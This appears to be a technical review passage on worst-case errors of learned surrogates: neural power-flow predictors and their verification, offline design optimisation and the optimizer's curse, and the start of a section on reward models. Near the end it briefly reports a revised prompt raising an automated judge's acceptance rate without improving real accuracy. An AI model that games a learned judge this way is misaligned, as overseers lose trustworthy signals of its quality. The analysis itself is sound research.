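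A typical surrogate takes the demands as input and predicts the output of every generator except one. That generator, at the "slack bus", supplies whatever the others don't, so total supply always matches total demand.

Researchers often measure how far a prediction breaks the limits, which is easier than measuring its error because it doesn't require solving the problem the network approximates. The size of a violation is also a lower bound on the error. The correct solution respects every limit, so a prediction that exceeds a generator's maximum by 50 MW is at least 50 MW from that generator's correct output.

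### Finding the worst case with a mixed-integer program

In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) introduced a method for computing the largest constraint violation in a network's predictions over a domain of demands. They let each load (the demand at one bus) vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum, and formulated the search for the largest violation as an optimisation problem.

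The difficulty is that the network is part of the problem. A ReLU unit with input a and output z = max(0, a) is not linear, so Venzke and colleagues give each one a switch b that must be 0 or 1. If l and u are lower and upper limits on a, with l below zero and u above it, four linear conditions describe the unit exactly:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ a
- z ≤ u·b
- z ≤ a − l·(1 − b)

With b = 0, the first and third conditions force z to be 0, and the second then requires a to be at most 0. With b = 1, the second and fourth force z to equal a, and the first then requires a to be at least 0. The rest of the network is linear, and so are the DC line flows. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers exist for such programs.

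Such a solver tracks a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case violation. The lower bound is the largest violation it has found so far at an actual demand pattern. It gets the upper bound by letting undecided switches take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxation allows every real case plus some impossible ones, so its maximum can't be below the true one. The solver then fixes some switches at 0 or 1, recomputes the upper bound for each branch, and discards any branch whose upper bound is below the largest violation found. When the two bounds meet, the answer is exact. If the solver runs out of time first, the worst case lies between them.

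Like the mixed-integer program, Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues applied to the ACAS Xu networks, splits units into their two cases. It checks whether a property holds, while the mixed-integer program returns the size of the worst violation and the demands that cause it.

The networks had three hidden layers of 50 units, which gives up to 2^150 combinations of switches. To keep this manageable, Venzke and colleagues set 80% of the weights to zero during training and computed the limits l and u as tightly as they could. On a laptop, computing these limits took 3.4 minutes on average and finding the worst case took 1.4 minutes.

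One of their shortcuts weakens the proof. If a unit was on for every demand pattern in the data, or off for every one, they fixed its switch at that value, which settled 56.5% of the switches. But a unit that is off in every sample might still turn on in an unsampled part of the input range, and fixing its switch excludes that part from the search. The violations that the solver found are real, but unless l and u show that the fixed units can't switch, the true worst case could be larger than the reported one.

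### Average, sampled and worst-case violations

Venzke and colleagues applied the method to seven test grids with 9 to 300 buses. For each grid, they sampled 100,000 demand patterns, used 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained five networks. The table gives violations of the generator limits in MW, averaged over the five networks.

| Buses | Loads | Average on the test set | Largest in all 100,000 samples | Worst case over the domain | Worst case ÷ largest sampled |
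|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 0.07 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 21 | 0.00 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| 39 | 21 | 0.71 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 5.2 |
| 57 | 42 | 0.24 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 5.6 |
| 118 | 99 | 8.21 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 6.7 |
| 162 | 113 | 9.11 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 6.9 |
| 300 | 199 | 15.33 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 7.7 |

On the 118-bus grid, the average violation is 8.2 MW, about 0.2% of the grid's maximum demand, while the worst case is 997.8 MW, or 23.5%. The largest violation found in 100,000 samples is much closer in megawatts to the average than to the worst case. The gap between the largest sampled violation and the worst case also widens as the number of loads grows, as one would expect if the worst cases are in corners of the input range.

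For line limits, the largest ratio was again on the 118-bus grid, where the largest sampled violation was 15.6 MW and the worst case was 510.8 MW, 32.7 times as large. Over both kinds of limit, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the largest sampled violation. On the 57-bus grid, however, the solver found that no demand pattern in the domain breaks a line limit.

In 18 of the 35 networks, the worst generator violation was at the slack bus, where the generator makes up for the errors of all the others. These errors usually partly cancel, but in the worst case they can all have the same sign.

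Venzke and colleagues also computed the error itself, the distance between the predicted and the optimal output. They added the DC problem's optimality conditions to the program, so that it contained both the surrogate and the target. On the 118-bus grid, the largest error at any generator averaged 3.35% of that generator's range over the test set. It reached 35% in the samples and 266% in the worst case. These programs are harder to solve, and for the two largest grids the solver couldn't close the gap between the largest error it had found and its upper bound within three hours.

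Sampling each load independently may have made the networks look more accurate than they would be in real operation, because high and low loads mostly cancelled out. If 99 loads of equal size each vary independently between 60% and 100%, the total has a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points around 80%, and 100,000 samples would almost never include a total above 86%. Real loads tend to rise together, for instance in a heatwave, so demand can move towards a corner of the input range without an attack.

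### Worst inputs on the boundary

The worst demand patterns lay on the boundary of the domain, so Venzke and colleagues recomputed the worst case for the same networks on smaller domains, cutting an equal amount from both ends of each load's range. When they cut 8% of the maximum load from each end, so that each load varied between 68% and 92% of its maximum, every worst-case figure for the 39-, 57- and 118-bus grids fell below 20% of its original value.

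Some decrease was certain, since a smaller domain can't have a larger worst case. But the networks had hardly any training data in the smaller domain. A sampled load has a 60% chance of falling in the shorter range, so the probability that all 99 loads of the 118-bus grid do is 0.6^99, or about 10^−22. Even on the 39-bus grid, with 21 loads, only about two of the 100,000 samples would be in the smaller domain.

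Distance from the centre is a more likely explanation. If there are d loads, each measured as a share of its maximum, a typical sample lies about 0.115·√d from the centre of the domain. A corner of the full domain lies 0.2·√d from the centre, 1.7 times as far, so the network has to extrapolate there. A corner of the smaller domain lies 0.12·√d from the centre, about as far as a typical sample.

As a remedy, Venzke and colleagues propose training the network on a wider domain than the one in which it will be used. This is easy at the lower end. At the upper end, they had left out demands above 100% because the DC problem often has no solution there, so some customers would have to be cut off. An operator who needs good predictions at full load may therefore have no correct answers above full load to train on, and would then have to use the surrogate only at lower loads.

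### Training against a provable bound

Another approach is to change what the network learns to minimise. Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, added penalties for broken limits, and in one version for breaking the conditions of optimality, at sampled demand patterns. They then computed the worst case with the mixed-integer program. On the 118-bus grid it fell from 572 MW to between 177 and 246 MW, depending on the penalty, and the mean absolute error rose from 0.68% to between 0.69% and 1.24%. (Their networks were smaller than those of Venzke and colleagues, so the 572 MW isn't comparable with the 997.8 MW above.)

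These penalties still apply only at sampled inputs. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) instead penalise an upper bound on the violation over the whole input domain. Earlier attempts solved mixed-integer programs during training, which was too slow for large networks. Giraud and colleagues use CROWN, a much faster method that bounds the violation without finding the exact worst case.

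1. **Bound the units.** From the ranges of the loads, compute a range from l to u for the input of each ReLU unit.
2. **Replace each ReLU with two straight lines.** If the range includes zero, the line u·(a − l)/(u − l) is never below the unit's output, and a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is never above it.
3. **Combine the lines.** Substitute them layer by layer until two linear functions of the loads enclose the network's output.
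4. **Find the maximum.** A linear function is largest when each load with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each load with a negative one is at its lower limit. This takes one formula and no search.

The bound is valid but can be loose. If a unit's input ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line is (a + 1)/2, which gives 0.5 at a = 0, where the unit outputs 0. These overestimates add up from layer to layer and grow with the size of the domain. Several extensions tighten the bound. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lower lines, β-CROWN splits units into on and off cases, and GenBaB splits other nonlinear functions. Together they form the verifier α,β-CROWN, which placed first in the 2026 competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

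The basic CROWN bound is differentiable, so gradient descent can reduce it like any other term of the loss. Giraud and colleagues minimise

L_base + Λ · Σ_c (1/N_c) · Σ_n v_c,n

Here L_base contains the ordinary squared error and penalties at the samples. The limits fall into classes c (generators, voltages and lines), with N_c limits in each class. The term v_c,n is the CROWN bound on the violation of limit n in class c, and Λ weights the penalty.

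They tried two kinds of network. A "power network" predicts the generators' settings, and a conventional solver then works out the rest of the grid's state. CROWN can't compute bounds through that solver, so it can bound only the generator settings. A "voltage network" predicts the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give all the other quantities, so CROWN can bound every quantity that has a limit. These formulas contain products of voltages and currents, and the bound on a product is tighter when the ranges of its two factors are narrow.

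Training the voltage networks therefore had three phases. For the first 50 of 1,000 passes through the data, only L_base applied. From pass 50, the penalty covered voltages and line currents, which narrowed their ranges. From pass 300, it also covered the generators.

Giraud and colleagues computed the final bound with the full α,β-CROWN verifier. It can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so they used binary search to look for the lowest one. If the verifier proved the midpoint of the current interval, the midpoint became the new upper end. If it found a counterexample, the violation there became the new lower end. If it ran out of time, the midpoint became the lower end. After a timeout, the lower end is no longer a violation that has been found, so even a narrow final interval doesn't locate the worst case. The upper end, which they report, is still a valid bound.

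### Tighter bounds with similar test results

Giraud and colleagues tested grids of 57 to 793 buses, again with loads between 60% and 100%, but with realistic correlations between the loads. The next table compares voltage networks with and without the CROWN penalty. Violations are in "per unit", multiples of a base value, which for power is usually 100 MW. The second column gives the largest generator violation in 5,000 test cases, and the next three give upper bounds over the whole domain.

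| Buses and training | Generators, largest found | Generators, bound | Lines, bound | Voltages, bound | Cost accuracy | Accuracy of demand at each load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57, ordinary | 0.10 | 68.89 | 10.96 | 3.44 | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| 57, with CROWN | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| 118, ordinary | 1.21 | 70.98 | 8.25 | 1.32 | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| 118, with CROWN | 1.48 | 2.32 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
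| 300, ordinary | 3.80 | 171.85 | 5.28 | 2.73 | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| 300, with CROWN | 3.70 | 17.20 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 95.8% | 96.0% |
| 793, ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 | 38.33 | 53.0 | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| 793, with CROWN | 0.76 | 4.66 | 2.12 | 0.35 | 98.8% | 84.9% |

The bounds are upper limits on the worst-case violation, and nobody has found inputs that reach them. For the ordinary 793-bus network, the bound of 3,820 per unit is 382,000 MW on a base of 100 MW, about 29 times the grid's entire nominal demand. The largest violation in tests of that network was 0.75, so its true worst case is somewhere between 0.75 and 3,820. Giraud and colleagues attribute the large bounds to loose relaxations and to time limits of 100 seconds for the two smaller grids and 300 seconds for the two larger ones.

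This also makes it hard to say how much the CROWN penalty improved the networks. It cut the bounds on generator violations by factors of 10 to 820, but the largest violations in the tests barely changed, and in three of four cases they rose slightly. Gradient descent can lower the bound by reducing real violations or by making the network easier to bound, and these figures don't separate the two effects. On the 118-bus grid, the worst case is between 1.21 and 70.98 for the ordinary network and between 1.48 and 2.32 for the one trained with CROWN, so the second network could have the larger worst case. Giraud and colleagues measured the reduction in the bounds, but they conclude that their method reduced the worst-case violations themselves by one to two orders of magnitude.

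The tighter bounds are still useful, because an operator can plan for a violation of at most 2.32, while a limit of 70.98 is too loose to help much. For the lines of the 57-bus grid, the bound is zero, which is exact because a violation can't be negative.

The loss of accuracy was mostly small. The voltages that a network predicts imply a certain demand at each load, which should match the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the match fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for ordinary power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power, and training took 1.42 times as long. For the power networks, the penalty did not reduce accuracy on the cost measure, and it lowered the bounds on generator output by roughly 45% to 90%.

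The penalty also uses an average, the mean over all limits of a class. On the 118-bus grid, it brought the bounds for more than 70% of the generator limits below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's bound was still 10.83%. Operators can cap a generator's setting at its limit, but they cannot cap voltages and line flows directly.

Giraud and colleagues also repeated the experiment with smaller domains. Nearly all the bounds for the power networks shrank to almost zero, which is consistent with the earlier finding about errors at the boundary. The bounds for the voltage networks stayed large even on very small domains, which they again attributed to loose relaxations.

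### Closing the gap from both sides

More computing time and tighter relaxations would lower the upper bounds. Networks that predict the voltages of only some buses would be easier to bound, and Giraud and colleagues plan to try them. Improving the lower bounds would take a better search than 5,000 random cases. For DC networks, *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath, Tanneau and colleagues, 2024) combines a faster search for large violations with a CROWN-type verifier.

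In *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, Parker (2026) searched for large errors in a surrogate that predicts the state of a 14-bus AC grid from generator settings. Parker put the surrogate and the exact power flow equations into one optimisation problem and maximised the difference between their results at the same input. The search found 23 points, with errors of up to 3.7 per unit in reactive power and 0.08 per unit in voltage.

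In a second experiment, Parker looked for the smallest change to a training point that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94 per unit) when the true voltage was 0.90 or less. The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two inputs. Many of the changed inputs were voltages close to their lower limit. Parker suggests adding training data near those limits, which is similar to the wider-domain remedy.

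Over the 87 points from both experiments, the network's mean squared error averaged 0.7 and reached 5.7. On its 48,600 training points it was about 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.0004. The network does make the errors found, but the solver searches locally and may miss larger ones, so 5.7 is a lower bound on the worst error. Parker also held the loads fixed, so the search did not cover errors at other loads.

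Exact answers are still limited to small or simple problems. In *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, Tekeler (2026) studies how large a correction a DC prediction could need to satisfy all limits. With a mixed-integer solver and CROWN bounds, Tekeler got exact answers for grids with 3 and 14 buses, but a 55% gap remained at 37 buses. The AC problems in the verification competition cover much smaller domains than 60% to 100% of every load. Ladner and colleagues explain that the task in each problem is to verify whether violations stay within a tolerance when the loads change slightly from one known pattern. The designers choose the size of the change and the tolerance so that a simple gradient search finds no counterexample.

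Many new surrogates still come with average scores. *LUMINA* (2026), a benchmark for AC surrogates that work on several grids, measures violations by their mean over test samples. *GENCO* (2026) presents a neural solver whose mean error in the balance of supply and demand at each bus is below 1% of the mean power. The paper also reports worst-case errors of several times the mean power for its own model and all the models it compares. These errors come from test data, so they are only lower bounds on the true worst case.

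### Certifying one answer at a time

Klamkin and colleagues argue against deciding whether to use a surrogate by proving a bound for the whole domain. They instead check each answer when it is needed. Earlier work had found surrogates whose predictions cost less than 1% more than the optimum on average but more than 100% more in the worst case. Such a surrogate would fail any worst-case screening, even if only a tiny share of its answers were bad.

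Every linear program has a "dual", a second problem whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the optimal cost of the first. One network predicts a feasible way to run the generators, at cost φ, and another predicts a feasible solution to the dual, with value ψ. The optimal cost lies between ψ and φ, so the prediction's cost exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction (φ − ψ)/ψ. The system returns the prediction if this fraction is within the user's tolerance, and otherwise runs the conventional solver.

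On the 9,241-bus grid, with a tolerance of 1%, the combined system was 925 times as fast as the conventional solver alone. With a tolerance of 0.5% it was 64 times as fast, because more answers failed the check. The user never gets an answer outside the tolerance, so in a region where the networks predict poorly, the system becomes slower rather than less accurate. If demand moved into such a region and stayed there, most of the speed advantage would disappear.

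The guarantee covers only cost, and this version of the problem heavily penalises line overloads but doesn't forbid them, so a certified answer can still overload a line. The method extends to other convex problems, but AC optimal power flow isn't convex, so its optimal value can differ from its dual's. A correct AC prediction could then fail the check because the dual's best lower bound is too low.

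## Design optimisation: searching a learned model for the best molecule, material or machine

A grid operator can run a conventional solver whenever a prediction fails a check. A chemist who wants a better molecule has no such fallback, because evaluating the target means making the molecule and measuring it. Offline model-based optimisation tries to find a better design using only records of past ones. Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Design-Bench*, describe the simplest way to do it:

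1. Collect past designs x and their measured quality y.
2. Fit a surrogate s to them by minimising the average squared error.
3. Start from a good known design and climb the surrogate by gradient ascent, x ← x + η·∇s(x), for a fixed number of steps of size η.
4. Build and measure the designs where the climb ends.

The search takes no new measurements, so nothing corrects the surrogate along the way. The result can still be better than any design in the records. Suppose that quality is a sum of parts that depend on separate inputs, and that the records contain the best setting of each part but never all of them together. A search using a surrogate that has learned the parts can combine those settings. But to do so it has to move away from the recorded designs, towards inputs where the surrogate had little or no training data.

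### The optimizer's curse

Even a search that stays among familiar designs tends to pick one that the surrogate overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Suppose there are N designs with true values V_i and estimates X_i = V_i + ε_i, where each error ε_i averages zero. Let c be the design with the highest estimate, and b the design that is truly best. Since X_c is the highest estimate, it is at least X_b, and taking averages gives

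E[X_c] ≥ E[X_b] = V_b ≥ E[V_c]

So the chosen design's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if errors could make the wrong design rank first.

The effect is easiest to calculate when all N designs are equally good and the model's errors are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The design with the highest predicted score is then the one with the largest error, so the overestimate is the largest of N random errors. All N errors are below t with probability Φ(t)^N, where Φ(t) is the probability that a single error is below t. For 1,000 designs, this probability reaches one half at t = 3.2. The mean overestimate is also about 3.2 standard deviations, although the mean absolute error across all designs is only 0.8. The mean overestimate is 0.85 for three designs and 4.9 for a million.

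Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give a limit for a wider class of errors with mean zero and scale σ: the average overestimate is at most 2σ·√(ln N), which is 5.3σ for 1,000 designs. (Picking the best of many sampled answers by a learned score has the same problem.)

In the example, the user is disappointed but loses nothing, because every other design was just as good. The loss that matters is regret, which is the true value of the best available design minus that of the chosen one. Regret can be much larger or smaller than the disappointment.

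Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods. In the simplest case, true values vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ, and errors have standard deviation σ. The adjusted estimate is

μ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) · (X_i − μ)

If all designs are equally good, τ is 0, every estimate becomes μ, and the disappointment disappears. But shrinking all estimates by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so this adjustment corrects the forecast for the chosen design without changing which design is chosen. It also requires a value for σ, which is hard to get for designs unlike any in the records.

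### Leaving the data

If N random candidates come from the distribution that produced the test data, choosing one of them raises the average error at most N-fold, because it makes no input more than N times as likely.

Gradient ascent has no such limit, because it can reach regions that the data never covered. Errors there need not average to zero or be independent. If a network's score rises towards the edge of the data, it may well keep rising beyond it, whether or not the true quality does. More test data from the same distribution would not reveal the problem, and the Bayesian adjustment above does not address it.

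*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews theorems showing that a model's low average error can be of little help in finding the minimum of a function. One theorem concerns a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. An algorithm that can evaluate these functions at points of its choice can minimise them easily, and a learner can approximate them with a small average error from a moderate number of random samples (polynomial in the number of input variables). Yet no algorithm that has only polynomially many random samples can guarantee a point whose value is much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, because the location of the minimum depends on details of the function that such samples almost never reveal.

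Qian and colleagues also prove that accuracy everywhere is unnecessary. Suppose the target is convex with a slope of at most G, the domain has diameter R, and the surrogate's gradient is wrong by at most ζ at each of the T points that gradient descent visits. Then, with a suitable step size, the average of those points has a true value within

(G + ζ)·R/√T + ζ·R

of the minimum. More steps shrink the first term, while the second stays. The surrogate can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. The difficulty is that the path depends on the surrogate, so nobody knows before training where it has to be accurate.

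### Climbing a plain surrogate

Design-Bench is a set of eight tasks for comparing offline methods. Each method gets a fixed dataset, proposes 128 designs, and is usually scored on its best one. A score of 0 corresponds to the worst design in a larger dataset that is partly hidden from the method, and 1 to the best. A method can score above 1 if it finds a design better than any in the larger dataset.

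The plain method in the table below starts from the best 128 known designs and takes 200 steps of gradient ascent. The last column gives results for conservative objective models, a method described in the next subsection.

| Task | What the method designs | What scores the result | Best design in the data | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence, 8 letters | Complete table | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.973 |
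| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence, 10 letters | Complete table | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.730 |
| ChEMBL | Drug molecule | Learned model | 0.605 | 0.307 | 0.633 |
| NAS | Neural network architecture | Training the network | 0.436 | 0.433 | 0.459 |
| Superconductor | Chemical composition | Learned model | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.439 |
| Ant | Body of a walking robot | Simulation | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.944 |
| D'Kitty | Body of a walking robot | Simulation | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.949 |
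| Hopper | Weights of a robot's controller | Simulation | 1.0 | 1.035 | 2.056 |

Plain ascent did worse than the best known design on four of the eight tasks. The clearest case is Ant, where the starting points included the best known design, which scores 0.565, but the best of the 128 designs after 200 steps scored only 0.293. On Hopper, the result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.48) that the small gain means little.

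Plain ascent worked well on the two DNA tasks and on Superconductor. The data for TF Bind 8 contain about half of all possible sequences, so the search can't go far from them. Ant has 60 continuous inputs, so the search can go much further from its data.

Using the lowest prediction of five surrogates, instead of the prediction of a single surrogate, raised the score from 0.307 to 0.653 on ChEMBL and from 0.293 to 0.479 on Ant. The Ant score is still below that of the best known design.

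### Conservative objective models

A year earlier, the same four researchers had proposed a remedy. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, train the surrogate to give low scores at the points that gradient ascent would reach. Their loss is

½·E_data[(s(x) − y)²] + α·(E_climb[s(x)] − E_data[s(x)])

The first term is ordinary squared error. In the second, E_climb is the mean over the points where gradient ascent ends, and E_data is the mean over the recorded designs. Lowering scores at the end points alone could also pull down the scores of the recorded designs, and the last term counteracts this. Training repeats three steps:

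1. Draw designs from the data.
2. From each one, take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate.
3. Adjust the surrogate's weights to reduce the loss, which lowers its scores at the end points relative to the recorded designs.

After training, the method starts from the best known designs and again takes 50 steps, so that the search stays in the region where training has lowered the scores. If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search can't leave the data. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically during training to keep the gap between the two means below a limit. The limit is 0.5 for tasks with continuous inputs and 2.0 for discrete ones, after all quality values are rescaled to a standard deviation of 1.

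They prove that for a large enough α, and under simplifying assumptions about how the network trains, the surrogate doesn't overestimate the end points on average. A single end point's score can still be far too high.

In the Design-Bench table, the conservative model beats the best known design on all eight tasks. Its gain over plain ascent is largest on Ant and Hopper. On Superconductor, conservatism lowers the score from 0.518 with plain ascent to 0.439.

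In the 2021 paper, the conservative model averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, compared with 0.852 for the next best method and 0.750 for plain ascent. Much of that lead comes from the Hopper task. Without it, the conservative model averages about 0.81 and the closest other method about 0.80.

Stability is a more robust advantage of the conservative model. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true quality of the designs as the optimiser searched. With a plain surrogate, quality was good after a well-chosen number of steps and then fell, whereas with the conservative model it stayed high. This matters because someone working offline can't see the true quality and so doesn't know when to stop.

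The best of 128 designs is also a generous measure, because a user would have to build and test all of them to find it. The conservative model's median design scored 0.519 on Ant and 0.375 on Hopper, both below the best design in the data. The median design from plain ascent scored 0.134 on Ant and 0.092 on Hopper.

### Reducing a surrogate's sensitivity

In *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note that small changes to a network's weights can change its predictions a lot where data are scarce. They add random noise to the weights and define sensitivity as the probability that the network's mean prediction over the dataset moves by more than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. Their method, BOSS, adds this probability to the training loss as a penalty. Each round first adjusts the noise, within narrow limits, to maximise the sensitivity,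 then adjusts the network to reduce it.

The penalty can be added to most existing methods. Dao and colleagues tried it with 11 methods on six Design-Bench tasks. Scores rose in 56 of the 66 combinations, fell slightly in three and stayed the same in seven. They report an average improvement of 2.08 percentage points, which matches the mean of the 56 gains alone. The mean over all 66 combinations is about 1.75 points, or 1.3 if one gain of 30 points on TF Bind 10 is excluded.

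For plain gradient ascent on Ant, the penalty raised the score from 0.299 to 0.314, still far below that of the best known design. One possible reason is that BOSS measures sensitivity as an average over the recorded designs, while the harmful errors are at designs that the search reaches later.

### The best results of 2026, and what the benchmark can still distinguish

Qian and colleagues use their theorem about accuracy along the search path to motivate a method called UGTL, though they don't present it as a guarantee that the method works. UGTL first links recorded designs into paths of 64 that lead from poor designs to better ones. Each step goes to a nearby design, preferably in the direction that raises the average prediction of ten surrogates. When the surrogates disagree, the choice of direction is more random. A diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, then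 learns to continue these paths towards scores above any in the data. UGTL sorts the continuations with the highest predicted scores into 128 clusters and proposes one design from each.

They compared 25 methods on five tasks, with eight runs each. Another method in the table, LTR, trains the surrogate to rank designs correctly.

| | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 | TF Bind 10 | Mean rank |
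|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design in the data | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | |
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Conservative model | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| LTR | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |
| UGTL | 0.958 | 0.955 | 0.535 | 0.956 | 0.674 | 3.1 |

The robot tasks still separate methods that control extrapolation from those that don't, but the benchmark is much worse at ranking the leading methods. UGTL is clearly better than LTR on Ant and clearly worse on TF Bind 8, and the two differ by less than two standard errors on the other three tasks. Plain gradient ascent on the average of several surrogates has the highest TF Bind 8 score of all 25 methods (0.985).

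A more basic problem in some tasks is that the model that scores the proposals is itself a surrogate. For Superconductor, this model was trained on 21,263 known materials. Its ranking of held-out materials correlates at 0.92 with the true ranking, but that figure is also an average over familiar inputs. UGTL's top score of 0.535 on this task could partly reflect the scoring model's errors.

Surana, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident Oracles*, tested how much the ranking of design methods depends on such judges. They evaluated 12 methods for designing biological sequences with a judge retrained five times, changing only the random seed. On a task to design fluorescent proteins, three different methods came first depending on the seed. When they compared three judges with different architectures on the same task, one method came last according to two of them and second according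 to the third. On a DNA task, the same method won with all five seeds, but Surana and colleagues think it won by exploiting the judge's errors on unfamiliar sequences. Agreement between judges trained on the same data is therefore weak evidence that a design is good.

Researchers were still using both kinds of task in late 2026. *End-to-End Differentiable Diffusion Conditioning for Physics-Informed Optimization* (2026) uses only the two robot tasks and the two TF Bind tasks, none of which needs a learned judge. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) includes the DNA task from Surana and colleagues' study, again with a learned judge.

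### Does an optimiser behave like an adversary?

Trabucco and colleagues call the inputs that gradient ascent finds "adversarial", though they describe the resemblance to adversarial examples as superficial. John Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, objects to the analogy because an optimiser looks for high scores, not for inputs on which the model does badly. He thinks the two situations have little in common except that models are wrong on some inputs. He adds that an adversary can restrict the choice to a few deceptive options, whereas an optimiser with a wide choice can take the best design in the data. That is safe, but it rules out finding a better design.

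The usual reply is that a score is the sum of true quality and error, so selecting for high scores also selects for overestimates. How strong this effect is depends on how much true quality varies compared with the errors. Suppose that both are normal and independent, with standard deviations τ and σ. The average overestimate of the top-scoring design is then

σ²/√(σ² + τ²) · m

where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, about 3.2 for 1,000 designs. The next table compares an optimiser, which picks the highest score, with an adversary that picks the largest overestimate, for σ = 1 and 1,000 designs.

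| Spread of true quality (τ) | Optimiser's overestimate | Optimiser's regret | Adversary's overestimate | Regret caused by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 32.4 |

The optimiser and the adversary pick the same design only when all designs are equally good, and then the choice doesn't matter. When true differences are ten times as large as the errors, the optimiser finds a design that is nearly the best, and the analogy between the two is misleading. In *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), Smith and Winkler give similar figures for a choice between three options with errors of standard deviation 1. As the gap between neighbouring true values grows from 0 to 3, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.07, and the chance of choosing the best option rises from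 33% to 98%.

A surrogate can have large errors and still choose a good design. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate picks a design within ε of the best from every set of candidates if and only if it never reverses the order of two designs whose true values differ by more than ε. A surrogate that overestimates every design by the same amount therefore still picks the best one.

They also tested surrogates on problems where they knew the true value of every candidate, such as choosing the settings of a machine-learning program. Some random forests and nearest-neighbour models overestimated up to 33% of random candidates by more than the tolerance, but the chance that the top-scoring candidate was one of these fell to zero as the number of candidates grew. Predictions from these models are averages of measured values, so they can't exceed the highest one. Two linear models built by the same method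 overestimated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates. With 1,000 candidates to score, the first model's top-scoring candidate was never badly overestimated, while the second's always was.

The table assumes independence, which is least plausible when the search moves outside the training data. On Ant, gradient ascent made good designs worse even though nobody was looking for errors. An optimiser can do this much damage if the surrogate's errors grow in the direction it climbs. An adversary would look for such errors deliberately, anywhere in the input space.

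A few new measurements can show which case applies, if they are made on the designs that the surrogate selects. Ma and Zhao's audit draws a set of candidates, lets the surrogate choose one, measures only that one, and repeats. After about 300 rounds without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the chosen design is badly overestimated less than 1% of the time. Getting the same guarantee by testing random candidates takes about 30,000 measurements without a failure when each set has 100 candidates, because bad overestimates must then be rarer than 1 in 10,000.

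## Reward models: a learned judge of language-model answers, and errors among its highest scores

When developers improve a language model, the costly target function is often a person's judgement of its answers. Training needs judgements on far more answers than people could read, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers and train a reward model, usually an adapted language model, to predict them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a score. For mathematics and programming, the target can also be a check of the final result or a run of the program's tests.

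Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard form. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Training minimises the mean of log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_preferred)) over the comparisons. The usual test is accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. The loss and the accuracy are both averages over whichever answers were collected.

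The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two uses of a reward model. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. In training, an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Scores can also guide changes to a prompt. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that a revised prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used vocabulary that the judge tended to accept, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

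### True quality rises, then falls

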